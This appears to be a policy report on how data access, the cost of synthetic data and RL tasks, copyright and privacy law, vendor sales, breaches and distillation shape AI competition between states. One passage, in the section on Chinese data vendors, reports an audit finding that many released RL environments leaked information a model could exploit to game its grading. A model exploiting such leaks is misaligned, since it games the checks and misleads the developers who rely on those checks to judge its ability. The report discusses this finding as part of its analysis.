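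Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should pay more for each task. They assume 64 attempts, the number they give for DeepSeek-R1, and 500,000 tokens per attempt, and value the tokens at the price that customers paid for Grok 4:

64 × 500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens = $480

A developer who uses the task five times spends $2,400 on compute. Paying only $100 for the task would then be a false economy, because a bad task wastes far more than that in compute. They predicted that AI companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

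Their company, Mechanize, sells environments, so it benefits if buyers agree. The $15 is also a retail price, probably well above the cost of running the chips, and the 500,000 tokens were a forecast made when attempts averaged about 100,000. A bigger weakness is that they don't measure how much more a model learns from a $2,000 task than from a $100 one. The prices in Barber and Denain's interviews were mostly lower than the prediction. Still, a broken grader wastes every attempt at its task, so good tasks are especially valuable when compute is limited. If State A's archive supplied realistic tasks with reliable answers, its model would learn more from the same number of operations.

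### What synthetic data costs in compute

By the usual rules of thumb, a model needs about 2 operations per parameter to generate a token and about 6 to train on one. If the generating model and the model being trained each have N parameters, generating a corpus and training on it takes about 8N operations per token, a third more than the 6N needed for training alone. Rewriting existing text takes more compute, as Roberts and colleagues point out, because the rewriting model also has to process the source. Discarding poor output further increases the compute needed for each token kept.

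The table shows how this would affect State B, which can train its 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 32 trillion tokens if it spends no compute on generating the text.

| Source of the training text | Making it | Training on it | Added cost | Tokens State B can afford |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collected from the web | 0 | 6N | none | 32 trillion |
| Written by a model of the same size | 2N | 6N | one third | 24 trillion |
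| Rewritten by a model of the same size | 4N | 6N | two thirds | 19 trillion |
| Written by a model of the same size, with one token in four good enough to keep | 8N | 6N | four thirds | 14 trillion |
| Rewritten by a model 200 times smaller | 0.02N | 6N | 0.3% | 32 trillion |

Rewriting can take very little compute because the rewriter doesn't need to be large. *BeyondWeb* found only small gains from increasing the rewriter's size beyond 3 billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues found no consistent gain beyond about 8 billion. Nobody has shown that this holds for frontier models. If it does, State B could rewrite its whole corpus for less than half a percent of its compute. It would still need a large generator for text that contains difficult reasoning, because a small model can't produce the harder proofs. Developers also have to discard more attempts at difficult problems, so the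 high-compute rows of the table apply mostly to that kind of text.

Counting operations can understate how much chip time synthetic data takes, because chips often wait for memory while a model generates text. Yu and Xiong measured chip hours instead and found that training and running the rewriters took 19% of the total for their model of 1.1 billion parameters. A developer can spread that time across several models by using the same synthetic text for each.

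Reinforcement learning uses far more compute per task. In Erdil and colleagues' example, the model generates 32 million tokens for one task and then learns from them. Together, these steps take about 8 operations per active parameter per token, or 2.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations for a model with 100 billion active parameters. Using 100,000 tasks five times each would take 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about 4% of the compute for State B's training run. If all 1.6 trillion parameters were active, the share would be 68%. At $1,000 per task, the tasks would also cost State B $100 million.

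If State A turned its files into reinforcement-learning tasks, it would need as much compute for the attempts as State B, so the attempts alone do not put State B behind. State A has an advantage when its archive contains experts' full solutions. It can train on a recorded solution for 6 operations per parameter and token, while State B would use 64 × 8 = 512 to search for a solution of the same length by trial and error, about 85 times as much. This ratio somewhat overstates State B's disadvantage, because its model also learns from its mistakes. But State B still uses compute to make up for missing data, so under equal compute it has less left for everything else.

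### Where substitutes work, and where they need real records

Synthetic data and reinforcement-learning environments can best replace held data in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Even there, text generated from a fixed set of sources seems to have limits. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) tested mathematical training data made from web documents. The gains levelled off at around 300 billion tokens, according to Roberts and colleagues' summary. Reinforcement learning may go further, because the model can discover solutions that the sources don't contain.

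Using software is nearly as favourable a case. State B can easily copy an accounting program, but the company it invents to use the program is likely to be tidier than a real one, with no duplicate suppliers or ten-year-old workarounds. A model trained only on such companies may fail in a real office.

Doctors can grade some medical tasks, but others can be graded only once the outcome is known. State B can pay doctors to write difficult cases, or to write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer must include, which a model can then use to grade answers. This works for questions that doctors know how to answer, but they can't say which claims an insurer will refuse or which patients will be back in hospital within 30 days. In the NYU Langone experiments, general models predicted both poorly until the researchers trained them on recorded outcomes. Training on invented patients and outcomes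 would only teach State B's model to reproduce the predictions of whatever model generated them.

State B could start recording outcomes in its own hospitals. It would have its first readmission results in a month, but more compute would not shorten a ten-year study of heart disease. For outcomes that take years to observe, an old archive could give State A a lead of several years.

A simulation can grade a proposed alloy or drug only as well as the theory behind the simulation, so a laboratory eventually has to make and test the real material. State A's records of failed experiments would save it from repeating them, while State B, without those records, would have to pay to run the experiments itself. Robot developers face the same limit when they simulate cloth and cables.

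Institutional practice includes things like how a tax office decides which companies to inspect. Written rules explain only part of this, and a model would have to learn the rest from case files or experienced officials. State B probably loses little by not having State A's tax files, because its own tax office works differently. State B needs its own files, or interviews with its own inspectors.

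### Environments as another kind of privileged data

If State B tries to replace an archive it can't open with reinforcement-learning environments, it may find that companies won't share those either. Some AI companies build their own environments partly to keep their training priorities secret, according to Barber and Denain. Others pay for exclusive rights. Cursor can build tasks from its users' data. A company such as Salesforce knows the unusual cases in its own software better than any outsider who copies it, and may work with only one AI developer. Some firms resist altogether, such as Amazon, which has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over a shopping agent.

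State B can still hire its own programmers to copy a product. Whether foreign suppliers will sell to it is a separate problem.

An archive can also improve reinforcement-learning environments. State A's engineers could build a simulated railway control room from forty years of fault logs, which record real combinations of faults and their confirmed causes. State B's engineers would have to invent the faults and would probably leave out the strangest ones.

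### How many real records a substitute needs

An experiment could measure how much of an archive's value State B can replace. Power-grid faults would suit it, since engineers eventually find out what caused most of them. Four teams would start with the same model, the same number of operations and the same budget for experts and environments. One team would have the full archive, the second 10,000 real cases, the third 100 and the fourth none. The operation count would have to include grading, failed attempts and any text the teams throw away. The test would use faults that happened after training ended.

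The organisers would then give the team without records two, four and eight times as much compute. If it matched the team with the full archive using twice the compute, the archive would have a compute multiplier of 2 compared with the best substitute. If its scores levelled off below the other team's, extra compute could not replace the records. The organisers should repeat the experiment with software maintenance, where the multiplier ought to be close to 1, and with larger models, to see whether the gap shrinks as general ability improves.

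The result from the team with 100 cases might be the most informative. If that team did nearly as well as the team with the full archive, a state would need only enough real records to check that its environments and graders were realistic, and almost any state could collect that many.

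## Copyright, licences and privacy law as causes of unequal access

State B may have hospital records and libraries as good as State A's but still train models on worse data because its laws keep developers from using them. It could close this gap by passing a statute, without collecting any new records.

Copyright mostly governs books, journalism and web pages, which foreign developers can often copy too. Privacy and data-security law affects privileged data more directly because it governs records that are already hard to get.

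### Rules on training with copyrighted works

Training a model requires copying, because the developer downloads works, stores them and feeds copies through the model. Copyright law treats unauthorised copying as infringement unless an exception covers it.

| Place | Rule on training | Main provision or cases | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Fair use, which judges decide case by case | *Bartz v. Anthropic*, *Kadrey v. Meta*, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Unsettled for generative AI |
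| European Union | Companies may copy works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out | Articles 3 and 4 of the 2019 copyright directive | In force, but courts disagree about models that memorise |
| Japan | Anyone may copy for data analysis, with no opt-out, unless it unreasonably harms the owner | Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act | In force since 2019, with little case law on training |
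| China | No specific exception; public AI services must respect intellectual property | Rules on generative AI from 2023 | A draft government plan would widen the exceptions somewhat |

American judges weigh four factors when deciding whether copying is fair use: its purpose, the kind of work, how much of the work the developer took, and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 two California judges ruled mostly for AI companies. The judge in *Bartz* found that training language models on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. The judge in *Kadrey* thought unlicensed training would usually be unlawful, because models could flood the market with competing works. Meta won anyway because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of this, which Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, attributes to "poor lawyering".

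The first appeal ruling came on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, rejected the fair-use defence of Ross Intelligence. Ross, now defunct, had trained a legal search engine on summaries from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) notes that Ross's product competed with Westlaw and did not involve generative AI. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

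The scope of the ruling is disputed. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reads it as ruling out fair use wherever a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging. Under that reading, developers who have bought licences would have weakened their own fair use defence, since every deal is evidence of a market. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explained that the trial judge did count harm to a potential market for training data. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the appeals court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, so Mills's reading is probably too broad.

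The larger cases are still open. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling on 2 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that a judge heard Anthropic's fair-use argument in a suit over song lyrics on 21 October but did not decide. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that the judge later called the company's arguments "slippery". Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that a court ruled against music publishers in a dispute over more than 20,000 songs, but that they may amend their complaint.

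The US government has sided with developers in the *New York Times* case. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September, the Department of Justice argues that training on copyrighted text is fair use. The filing is only advisory, and it surprised key agencies, according to Fischer and Flynn (2026) in *Scoop*. In May 2025, the US Copyright Office had concluded only that some training may be fair use and some may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026).

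The European rule is clearer but gives copyright owners more control. Research organisations may mine any work they can lawfully access, while companies must respect an opt-out in machine-readable form. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court upheld a ruling that LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets, could copy a photograph, partly because the website's opt-out was in ordinary prose. A month earlier, a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics and the mining exception did not cover memorisation.

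Europe has also tried to stop developers from escaping the rule by training abroad. Recital 106 of the EU's AI Act expects any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to respect opt-outs, wherever it trained the model. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) describes the American position as exactly what the recital was meant to prevent. A recital guides the reading of a law but is not binding on its own. If the EU enforces this one, American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe will face much the same limit as European ones, but a government that trains a model for its own use will not.

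Japan's copyright exception covers companies and does not let owners opt out, but it does not apply where copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Official guidance gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for analysis. Some developers can therefore have access to commercial databases that others lack, even under one of the world's most permissive rules. *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States's Greatest Hurdle* (Hwang and Levine, 2025) lists Japan, Singapore and Israel as havens to which American developers might move.

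China's 2023 rules require developers of public AI services to respect intellectual property, but Hwang and Levine point out that the rules do not cover models for industry, research or other uses closed to the public. Ordinary copyright law still applies to those models. China's best-known cases, over images of the superhero Ultraman, dealt mainly with what AI services generated and only a little with training.

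Enforcement of copyright law may matter more than its wording. Hwang and Levine note that DeepSeek, in its paper on an image-reading model, names Anna's Archive, a site that offers pirated books, as a source of training text. They infer that the Chinese Communist Party cares more about models' output than about copyright. American companies used pirated books too, as the *Bartz* case showed, but Anthropic had to pay for it and DeepSeek so far has not.

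### What licensed data costs

Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay the authors in *Bartz* $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. This was the largest known copyright payout in American history. The payment is a poor guide to the price of a licence because it compensates authors for past piracy and gives Anthropic no right to use their future books. The judge had also accepted that Anthropic could buy and scan printed books, which costs far less than $3,000 each.

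Several companies have bought actual licences, for which the press has reported these sums:

| Owner | Developer | Reported price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News Corp | OpenAI | more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products |
| *New York Times* | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Reddit | Google | about $60 million a year |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | $5,000 per book for three years, shared with the author |

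These are small sums for a frontier developer. News Corp's licence costs about $50 million a year, or 0.3% of the $19 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on research compute in 2026. The Anthropic settlement would be about 8% of that budget.

Paying $3,000 per book for the 32 trillion tokens in one of the imaginary training runs would cost about $770 billion, since they would fill 256 million books of 100,000 words each. Web pages would surely be cheaper, but a developer would have to find and pay an enormous number of owners. Sag (2026), a law professor who filed a brief supporting fair use in the *New York Times* case, argues in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does in music, but not for billions. His practical point is hard to dispute, and the licences signed so far cover only a tiny fraction of what frontier models train on.

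A licence keeps data from rivals only if it is exclusive, and few well-known licences seem to be. Reddit licensed its posts to OpenAI a few months after its deal with Google, and the Associated Press has also made agreements with both companies. Owners can be paid twice for the same text. If exclusivity cost four to five times the ordinary price, as it does for reinforcement-learning environments, News Corp's archive would cost $200 million to $250 million a year. Rivals would still have the copies they had already made from the public web.

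An exclusive licence also shuts out other companies in the buyer's own country. To favour one state over another, owners would have to refuse foreign buyers as a group, as some proposals to control exports of commissioned data would require.

### Would strict copyright hand China the lead?

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the American government to protect training on copyrighted material, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Urges US Government to Codify 'Fair Use' for AI Training*. The company argued that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American developers lost fair use.

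Hwang and Levine explain why developers call the lawsuits an existential threat. American law sets damages at $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was intentional. For the 10.8 million works in the *New York Times* case, the total would be $8.1 billion at the lowest rate and $1.6 trillion at the highest. These totals assume that every work is eligible, and a court might find that many are not. Hwang is a lawyer for the publishing platform Substack, and Levine works for a think tank that has since filed a brief supporting OpenAI.

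If a developer went bankrupt, the United States would suffer a serious loss of companies, engineers and investment, but this would not show that American models had worse data. Assuming equal compute and equally good engineers sets most of that loss aside. The remaining question is how much worse a model would be if its developer had to pay for some text and do without the rest.

In its filing, the US Department of Justice argues more carefully than OpenAI. It predicts that compulsory licensing would hamper innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that do not consistently respect American copyright, but in a footnote it takes no position on whether a licensing system would be feasible. The department also worries that only the largest companies could afford the fees. That is a good argument about competition within the United States, but one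 well-funded company is enough to give a state a frontier model.

China has these disputes too. At least one Chinese publisher has forbidden AI training on a book, and China's developers are already short of Chinese text. They can also be sued in American courts when they sell abroad. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (August 2026) lists 138 lawsuits, including Disney's case against the Chinese developer MiniMax. An American judgment may be hard to collect in China, and it gives no protection against a model trained for the Chinese government alone.

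Having to pay copyright owners also need not stop a company from building leading models. Anthropic paid its settlement and went on releasing them. The American government has an even stronger option, because a statute that the Justice Department mentions in passing lets it use a copyrighted work, or authorise a contractor to use it on the government's behalf, without the owner's permission. The owner can claim compensation but cannot stop the use. A state that badly needed a restricted archive of books could therefore take it and pay later. The department says that it did not authorise OpenAI's copying.

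### Privacy law and the state's own developers

Privacy law can keep a state's own developers from using records the state already holds. NHS England's Foresight model, for example, was paused over its use of Covid-19 research data.

In the United States, a hospital may share health records without patients' consent once it has removed identifying details, or once an expert has judged the risk of identification to be very small. Identifying details are harder to remove from free-text notes than from tables, because a doctor may mention a patient's job or village mid-sentence. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what federal agencies may do with files on individuals.

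European law treats health records as a special category of data that developers may process only on listed grounds, such as explicit consent or certain kinds of research. From 2029, the EU's European Health Data Space should let approved users train algorithms on many kinds of health record inside secure systems. This would give European developers a legal way to use records from many countries, although approved users need not be European and their permits will limit what they can do.

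China's general privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, requires separate consent for many uses of sensitive information, such as medical records, but gives state bodies room to process data for their legal duties. Jernite, Chen and colleagues describe in *China's AI Policies* how the government gets public records to developers within these limits by authorising specialised organisations to process the records and sell the results under state supervision. Public-benefit use is free, while commercial users pay a fee that local authorities set below a central maximum. The United States has no national system like this, and Jernite and colleagues note that its Genesis Mission works through agreements with a small set of established partners.

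China's advantage here therefore comes more from organisation than from weaker privacy law. A ministry can give developers a product made from its files without giving them the files. Whether such products are useful for training depends on how much detail remains after processing.

### Controls on data that leaves the country

Since April 2025, an American rule has restricted the transfer of bulk sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and to companies and people tied to them. It applies above a threshold for each kind of data:

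- genetic sequences of more than 100 Americans
- fingerprints, face scans and similar identifiers of more than 1,000
- health or financial records of more than 10,000

The rule bans sales of such data and puts security conditions on many employment, investment and supplier contracts. It applies even to de-identified records, so an American hospital could sell 50,000 such patient histories to a developer in California but not to one in Beijing.

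China controls data exports through official assessments, certification and standard contracts. According to Jernite and colleagues, reforms in 2024 exempted transfers of non-sensitive information on up to 100,000 people a year, ten times the earlier limit. Data that contains neither personal information nor "important data" can generally be exported freely. The term "important data" is still vague, and regulators maintain catalogues of what it covers. Industrial records could qualify, so a foreign company might be unable to train a model at home on logs from its own Chinese factory.

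| Law | Effect on the state's own developers | Effect on foreign developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American health-privacy and federal-records law | Limits them | Limits them too |
| European data-protection law | Limits them | Limits them when they use Europeans' data |
| China's privacy law | Limits companies, with more room for state bodies | Limits them too |
| American bulk-data rule | Almost none at home | Bars many transfers to six countries |
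| China's controls on outgoing data | Little when they train in China | Limits what they can take home |

Export controls on data can hold back a rival's model only if the rival has no good substitute, and they don't improve the model of the state that imposes them. Lang1's results in New York and Boston suggest that patient records from one place can often substitute for those from another. China has plenty of patients, so the American rule probably does little to hold back its models in ordinary medicine. The rule could have more effect for rare diseases, or for genetic conditions that are uncommon in China.

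### What the legal differences cost a model

Web experiments by Fan and colleagues and Norwegian experiments by de la Rosa and colleagues suggest that a general model with plenty of other text loses little when its developer respects opt-outs or leaves out restricted books. Using only public-domain and openly licensed text is a stricter constraint. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on the Common Pile performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size and similar training compute. But those Llama models date from 2023, and better public corpora have appeared since. The Common Pile is also small for a frontier run. Its 8 terabytes hold perhaps 1.6 trillion tokens, so the imaginary states would have to repeat it about 20 times to reach 32 trillion. A country that banned training on any unlicensed text would probably fall behind at equal compute, but none of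 the four jurisdictions has such a rule.

Differences in copyright law between countries are small in practice. A European company can't train on sites that opt out, an American one risks an expensive lawsuit, and a Japanese or Chinese one has more freedom at home but faces other countries' rules when it sells abroad. For general ability, the compute multiplier from these differences is probably close to 1. It may be higher for subjects such as medicine and law, where publishers keep material behind paywalls, but developers can buy much of that material.

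Privacy law could matter more than copyright or licences, because it determines whether a developer can use state-held records at all, and scraping more web pages can't replace the outcomes recorded in them. The measured gains from such records are on narrow tasks, so a permissive law would mostly help a state build better specialist models. A rival with similar records could amend its own law, but its engineers would then have to start cleaning and linking the records, which the first state would already have done.

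## Whether a data advantage stays inside a country

State A's lead in data lasts only until State B gets the same data or something equally useful. State B could buy data from State A's suppliers, steal it from them, train on the outputs of State A's models (distillation), or download whatever State A publishes. Sales and distillation are the best-documented routes between the United States and China. They transfer commissioned data and what models have learned from it. Nobody has documented a similar flow of hospital files or tax records into a rival's models.

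### American data firms and their Chinese customers

Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and similar American companies hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write tasks and grading rules, which they sell to AI developers. In August 2026 Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with such firms. Roko's Basilisk's *The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter article about the report, says the figure came from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who relied on market-size estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) adds that the figure covers all data labelling, with no separate amount for reinforcement-learning environments.

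The known sales of individual companies add up to about $75 million, or 15% of the $500 million. AfterQuery has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers, according to the Forbes report. Mercor made $614 million in the first half of the year and got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese laboratories, which implies Chinese sales of roughly $25 million a year. The rest of the $500 million would have to come from firms that have not disclosed their Chinese sales.

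In December Mercor's chief executive put the Chinese share even lower, at under 1% of revenue, Kulikova reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. He was answering criticism from the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. But Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese AI developers as clients, according to Osawa in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

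Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimated that each leading AI laboratory was spending roughly $1 billion a year on such services. Even at $500 million, the six Chinese laboratories together would be spending about half as much as one leading American laboratory. But they may get more for each dollar, because vendors work out their methods on custom projects for American laboratories and then sell standard datasets to several buyers. A Chinese customer can therefore skip months of trial and error that American laboratories paid for.

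How much these purchases have improved Chinese models is hard to tell. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that environments from Surge played a large part in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, but it has not measured the effect. Mercor reports that post-training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 1,928 tasks prepared by Mercor's specialists raised the model's success rate on 480 separate tasks from 16.11% to 27.29%. At the typical prices that Barber and Denain heard, 1,928 tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. Mercor has an interest in advertising a good result, and the figures don't measure general ability, but they suggest that a buyer can clearly improve a model at one kind of work for very little money.

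ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, reported in November that data it had reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Mercor's account doesn't mention such a sale. ChinaTalk linked nine companies to work for Chinese laboratories but cautioned that its evidence varied by company.

This trade is unusual for the industry. Wu, Muldoon and Xia (2025) found in *Global data empires* that China and the United States largely rely on separate data annotation systems. According to Sixth Tone, Chinese internet companies fear leaks so much that they send sensitive labelling work to inland provinces instead of abroad. They regard the data as nearly a plan of their research, and Scale gives the same reason for refusing to sell to China.

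### Proposals to stop the sales

In the Lawfare article *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) argues that the US government could stop these sales under existing law. The US bulk-data rule already restricts sales of sensitive personal data to China. It rests on a 2024 executive order and on IEEPA, a statute that lets the president restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. But the rule excludes data that isn't about individuals, so it lets a vendor sell a simulated accounting office or a chemist's worked solutions to anyone.

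Dagher wants the president to sign a new order and the Justice Department to extend the rule. Sales to listed Chinese AI developers would be illegal. Before selling to anyone else, a vendor would have to find out who owns the customer and what it will train, and would be liable if it ignored obvious warning signs. The rule would cover data made to a customer's specification but not public datasets, because the First Amendment and an exemption in IEEPA for "informational materials" protect publishing.

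Dagher argues that the market is small enough to police such a rule, despite the usual objection that data is too easy to copy. By one industry count, four American companies have more than 75% of the market, and each has only a handful of well-known customers. Whistleblowers can also receive 10 to 30% of the penalties for IEEPA violations under existing law, which could tempt some of the tens of thousands of contractors these firms employ to report violations. He accepts that some data would still get through, but thinks raising China's costs is enough.

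However, his limit to made-to-order data may leave a large gap. Forbes reported that Chinese laboratories buy standardised datasets that vendors offer to several customers. A vendor could argue that a ready-made dataset is not a custom service. The Justice Department would have to write the definition carefully to cover such datasets without also restricting ordinary publishing.

Sean Cai, a data consultant, told Forbes that export limits would hurt American open-source developers, since only the two or three richest laboratories could afford to build expert networks of their own. This would be serious if it happened, but Mercor would be very unlikely to close over losing 1 or 2% of its revenue, though AfterQuery might have more trouble.

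More importantly, Chinese laboratories could get data from other suppliers. The experts live in dozens of countries and can work for anyone. Appen, an Australian company that is one of the oldest data suppliers, increasingly serves Chinese model builders, according to Palazzolo. China also has new suppliers of its own. Dagher notes that the American researcher Nathan Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in the spring and found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. But by November, Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) described a rush of investment that had reached China about six months after Silicon Valley. UniPat, a company less than a year old, was reportedly in talks to raise $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba and Tencent among the investors.

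Valuations are poor evidence of the quality of Chinese data. Osawa, in *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*, reports that the company valued at $1 billion had only $30 million in orders. According to Huxiu, Chinese laboratories have started to test what purchased data adds to a model and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was a mess. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, call the environments from domestic vendors unreliable. They also report that in two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi released, the project's history leaked information a model could exploit. They plan to offer audits to Chinese laboratories, so they have some interest in finding faults, but American laboratories complain of similar ones.

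An American ban would therefore probably slow Chinese laboratories most in its first year or two and bring more customers to Chinese vendors. Under equal compute, State B would also lose some chip time, because vendors now use models heavily to write and grade tasks. Dagher says Mercor spends more on model use than on its own employees.

Other American proposals are milder. Hovde wants the Commerce Department's export-control bureau to monitor foreign investment in annotation companies and the movement of their data across borders. King (2026) reports in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* that Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, argues against giving federal contracts to firms that sell to companies the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.

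China has been considering restrictions in the other direction. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* describes talks that could change the country's catalogue of restricted exports. Dagher adds that the commerce ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about keeping their key training data in China. Officials or advisers in both governments evidently think this data is worth guarding, though neither government has published an estimate of its value.

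### The breach at Mercor

On 30 March 2026 the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of data from Mercor, supposedly including candidates' profiles and personal details, video interviews with experts, source code and other company secrets. Kannegieter points out in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, an analysis for ChinaTalk, that outsiders did not know how much of this was annotated training data or information about the laboratories' methods.

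If the claimed size of four terabytes is right, most of the stolen data must be video, software and other bulky files. Four terabytes of plain text would be about 800 billion tokens, which is more than State A's whole hypothetical archive and far more than Mercor's contractors could have written. The theft could still be valuable, because a few thousand expert tasks with their grading rules take up very little space.

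The hackers allegedly asked $1 million for a non-exclusive copy, less than the at least $1.5 million that Mercor pays its contractors each day. Kannegieter sees this as a potential bargain for a rival, but the low price could also mean that the hackers had little training data to sell or that buyers doubted their claims. He expects Chinese laboratories to try to obtain such data but offers no evidence that any bought or used this set.

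Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because it feared the breach had exposed how it develops its models. It had still not resumed them in late July, according to Qiezi (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor was nonetheless in talks with investors by then to double its valuation to $20 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

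Kannegieter is mainly concerned about future thefts. A data vendor works for several laboratories at once, so one successful attack could expose data that each of them believed was exclusive. Companies may then spend less on custom data, because a rival could get it for a fraction of the cost. He concludes that the government should help vendors defend themselves, and that American control of advanced chips becomes more important if data can't be kept secret. When two states have equal compute, chips give neither an advantage, so a large leak could remove one of the few differences left between them.

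Stolen tasks also go out of date, because laboratories keep testing their models, finding new weaknesses and ordering more tasks to fix them. Someone who copied a vendor's files in March would not have the tasks ordered in June.

### Why a model's answers carry some of its data

Distillation works because a model's parameters, which hold what it learned from its data, determine its answers.

Suppose State A's model has learned from hospital records that a certain kind of patient has a 30% chance of returning within a month. State B describes such a patient and gets the answer "30%". To estimate that risk from its own files with a standard error of 5 percentage points, State B would need this many similar patients with known outcomes:

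0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.05<sup>2</sup> = 84

If State A's model is accurate, one short answer from it is as informative as 84 patient histories. State B could ask that model about 100,000 invented patients and train its own model on the answers. State B would copy any errors in the answers and learn nothing about conditions it didn't ask about. It couldn't check the answers without real patient outcomes.

Distillation also saves compute, because State B can train on State A's solutions to hard problems instead of finding its own by trial and error.

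*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways to use a stronger model's outputs to train a weaker one. A developer can train the weaker model on examples the stronger model writes or on its step-by-step reasoning. The developer can also have the stronger model clean other training data or grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. In the last two cases, the stronger model's judgement shapes the weaker one even if none of its text ends up in the training data.

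Most distillation is ordinary. Developers use it to make small versions of their own large models, and some sell tools for it. CNAS calls distillation adversarial when a developer under a rival state's control gets a model's outputs through unauthorised access.

### Accusations on both sides

In February 2026 OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek had used unauthorised distillation to improve its models, according to Semafor's *US firms accused Chinese rivals of training their AIs using American models* (2026). Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of together generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, but did not name those responsible.

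CNAS quotes Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges contain 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Split equally, that would give each company 50 billion to 133 billion. Each share would be 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for the supervised fine-tuning of R1, not larger "by orders of magnitude", as CNAS says. That is still a lot of material for post-training, but it would be about 1% of the text in State B's pre-training run.

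In April, a US House committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish such campaigns. In a memorandum the next day, the White House described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China and promised to help American companies. In July, the administration accused Moonshot of using "covert" methods to build its K3 model from Anthropic's Fable, though it did not say these were necessarily illegal, according to Fortune (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that more sanctions might follow.

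Beijing called such accusations groundless. It then made a similar accusation against US firms on 27 July, days after the threat of sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026). The commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models while developing their own, CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports. This is plausible because many of the best Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can run them and keep the outputs. Distillation would also be less of a grievance for China because it released those weights openly.

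### How much of China's progress distillation explains

Chinese developers clearly train on the outputs of American models. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents found that they are doing so in increasingly sophisticated ways (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). CNAS cites a Fudan University researcher who wants Chinese companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts". It also cites limited measurements by Epoch AI, which showed that distillation meaningfully improved models on specific benchmarks.

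None of this shows how far behind Chinese models would be without distillation. CNAS concedes that measuring this directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American outputs, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. The data and models are also private. CNAS instead argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help them.

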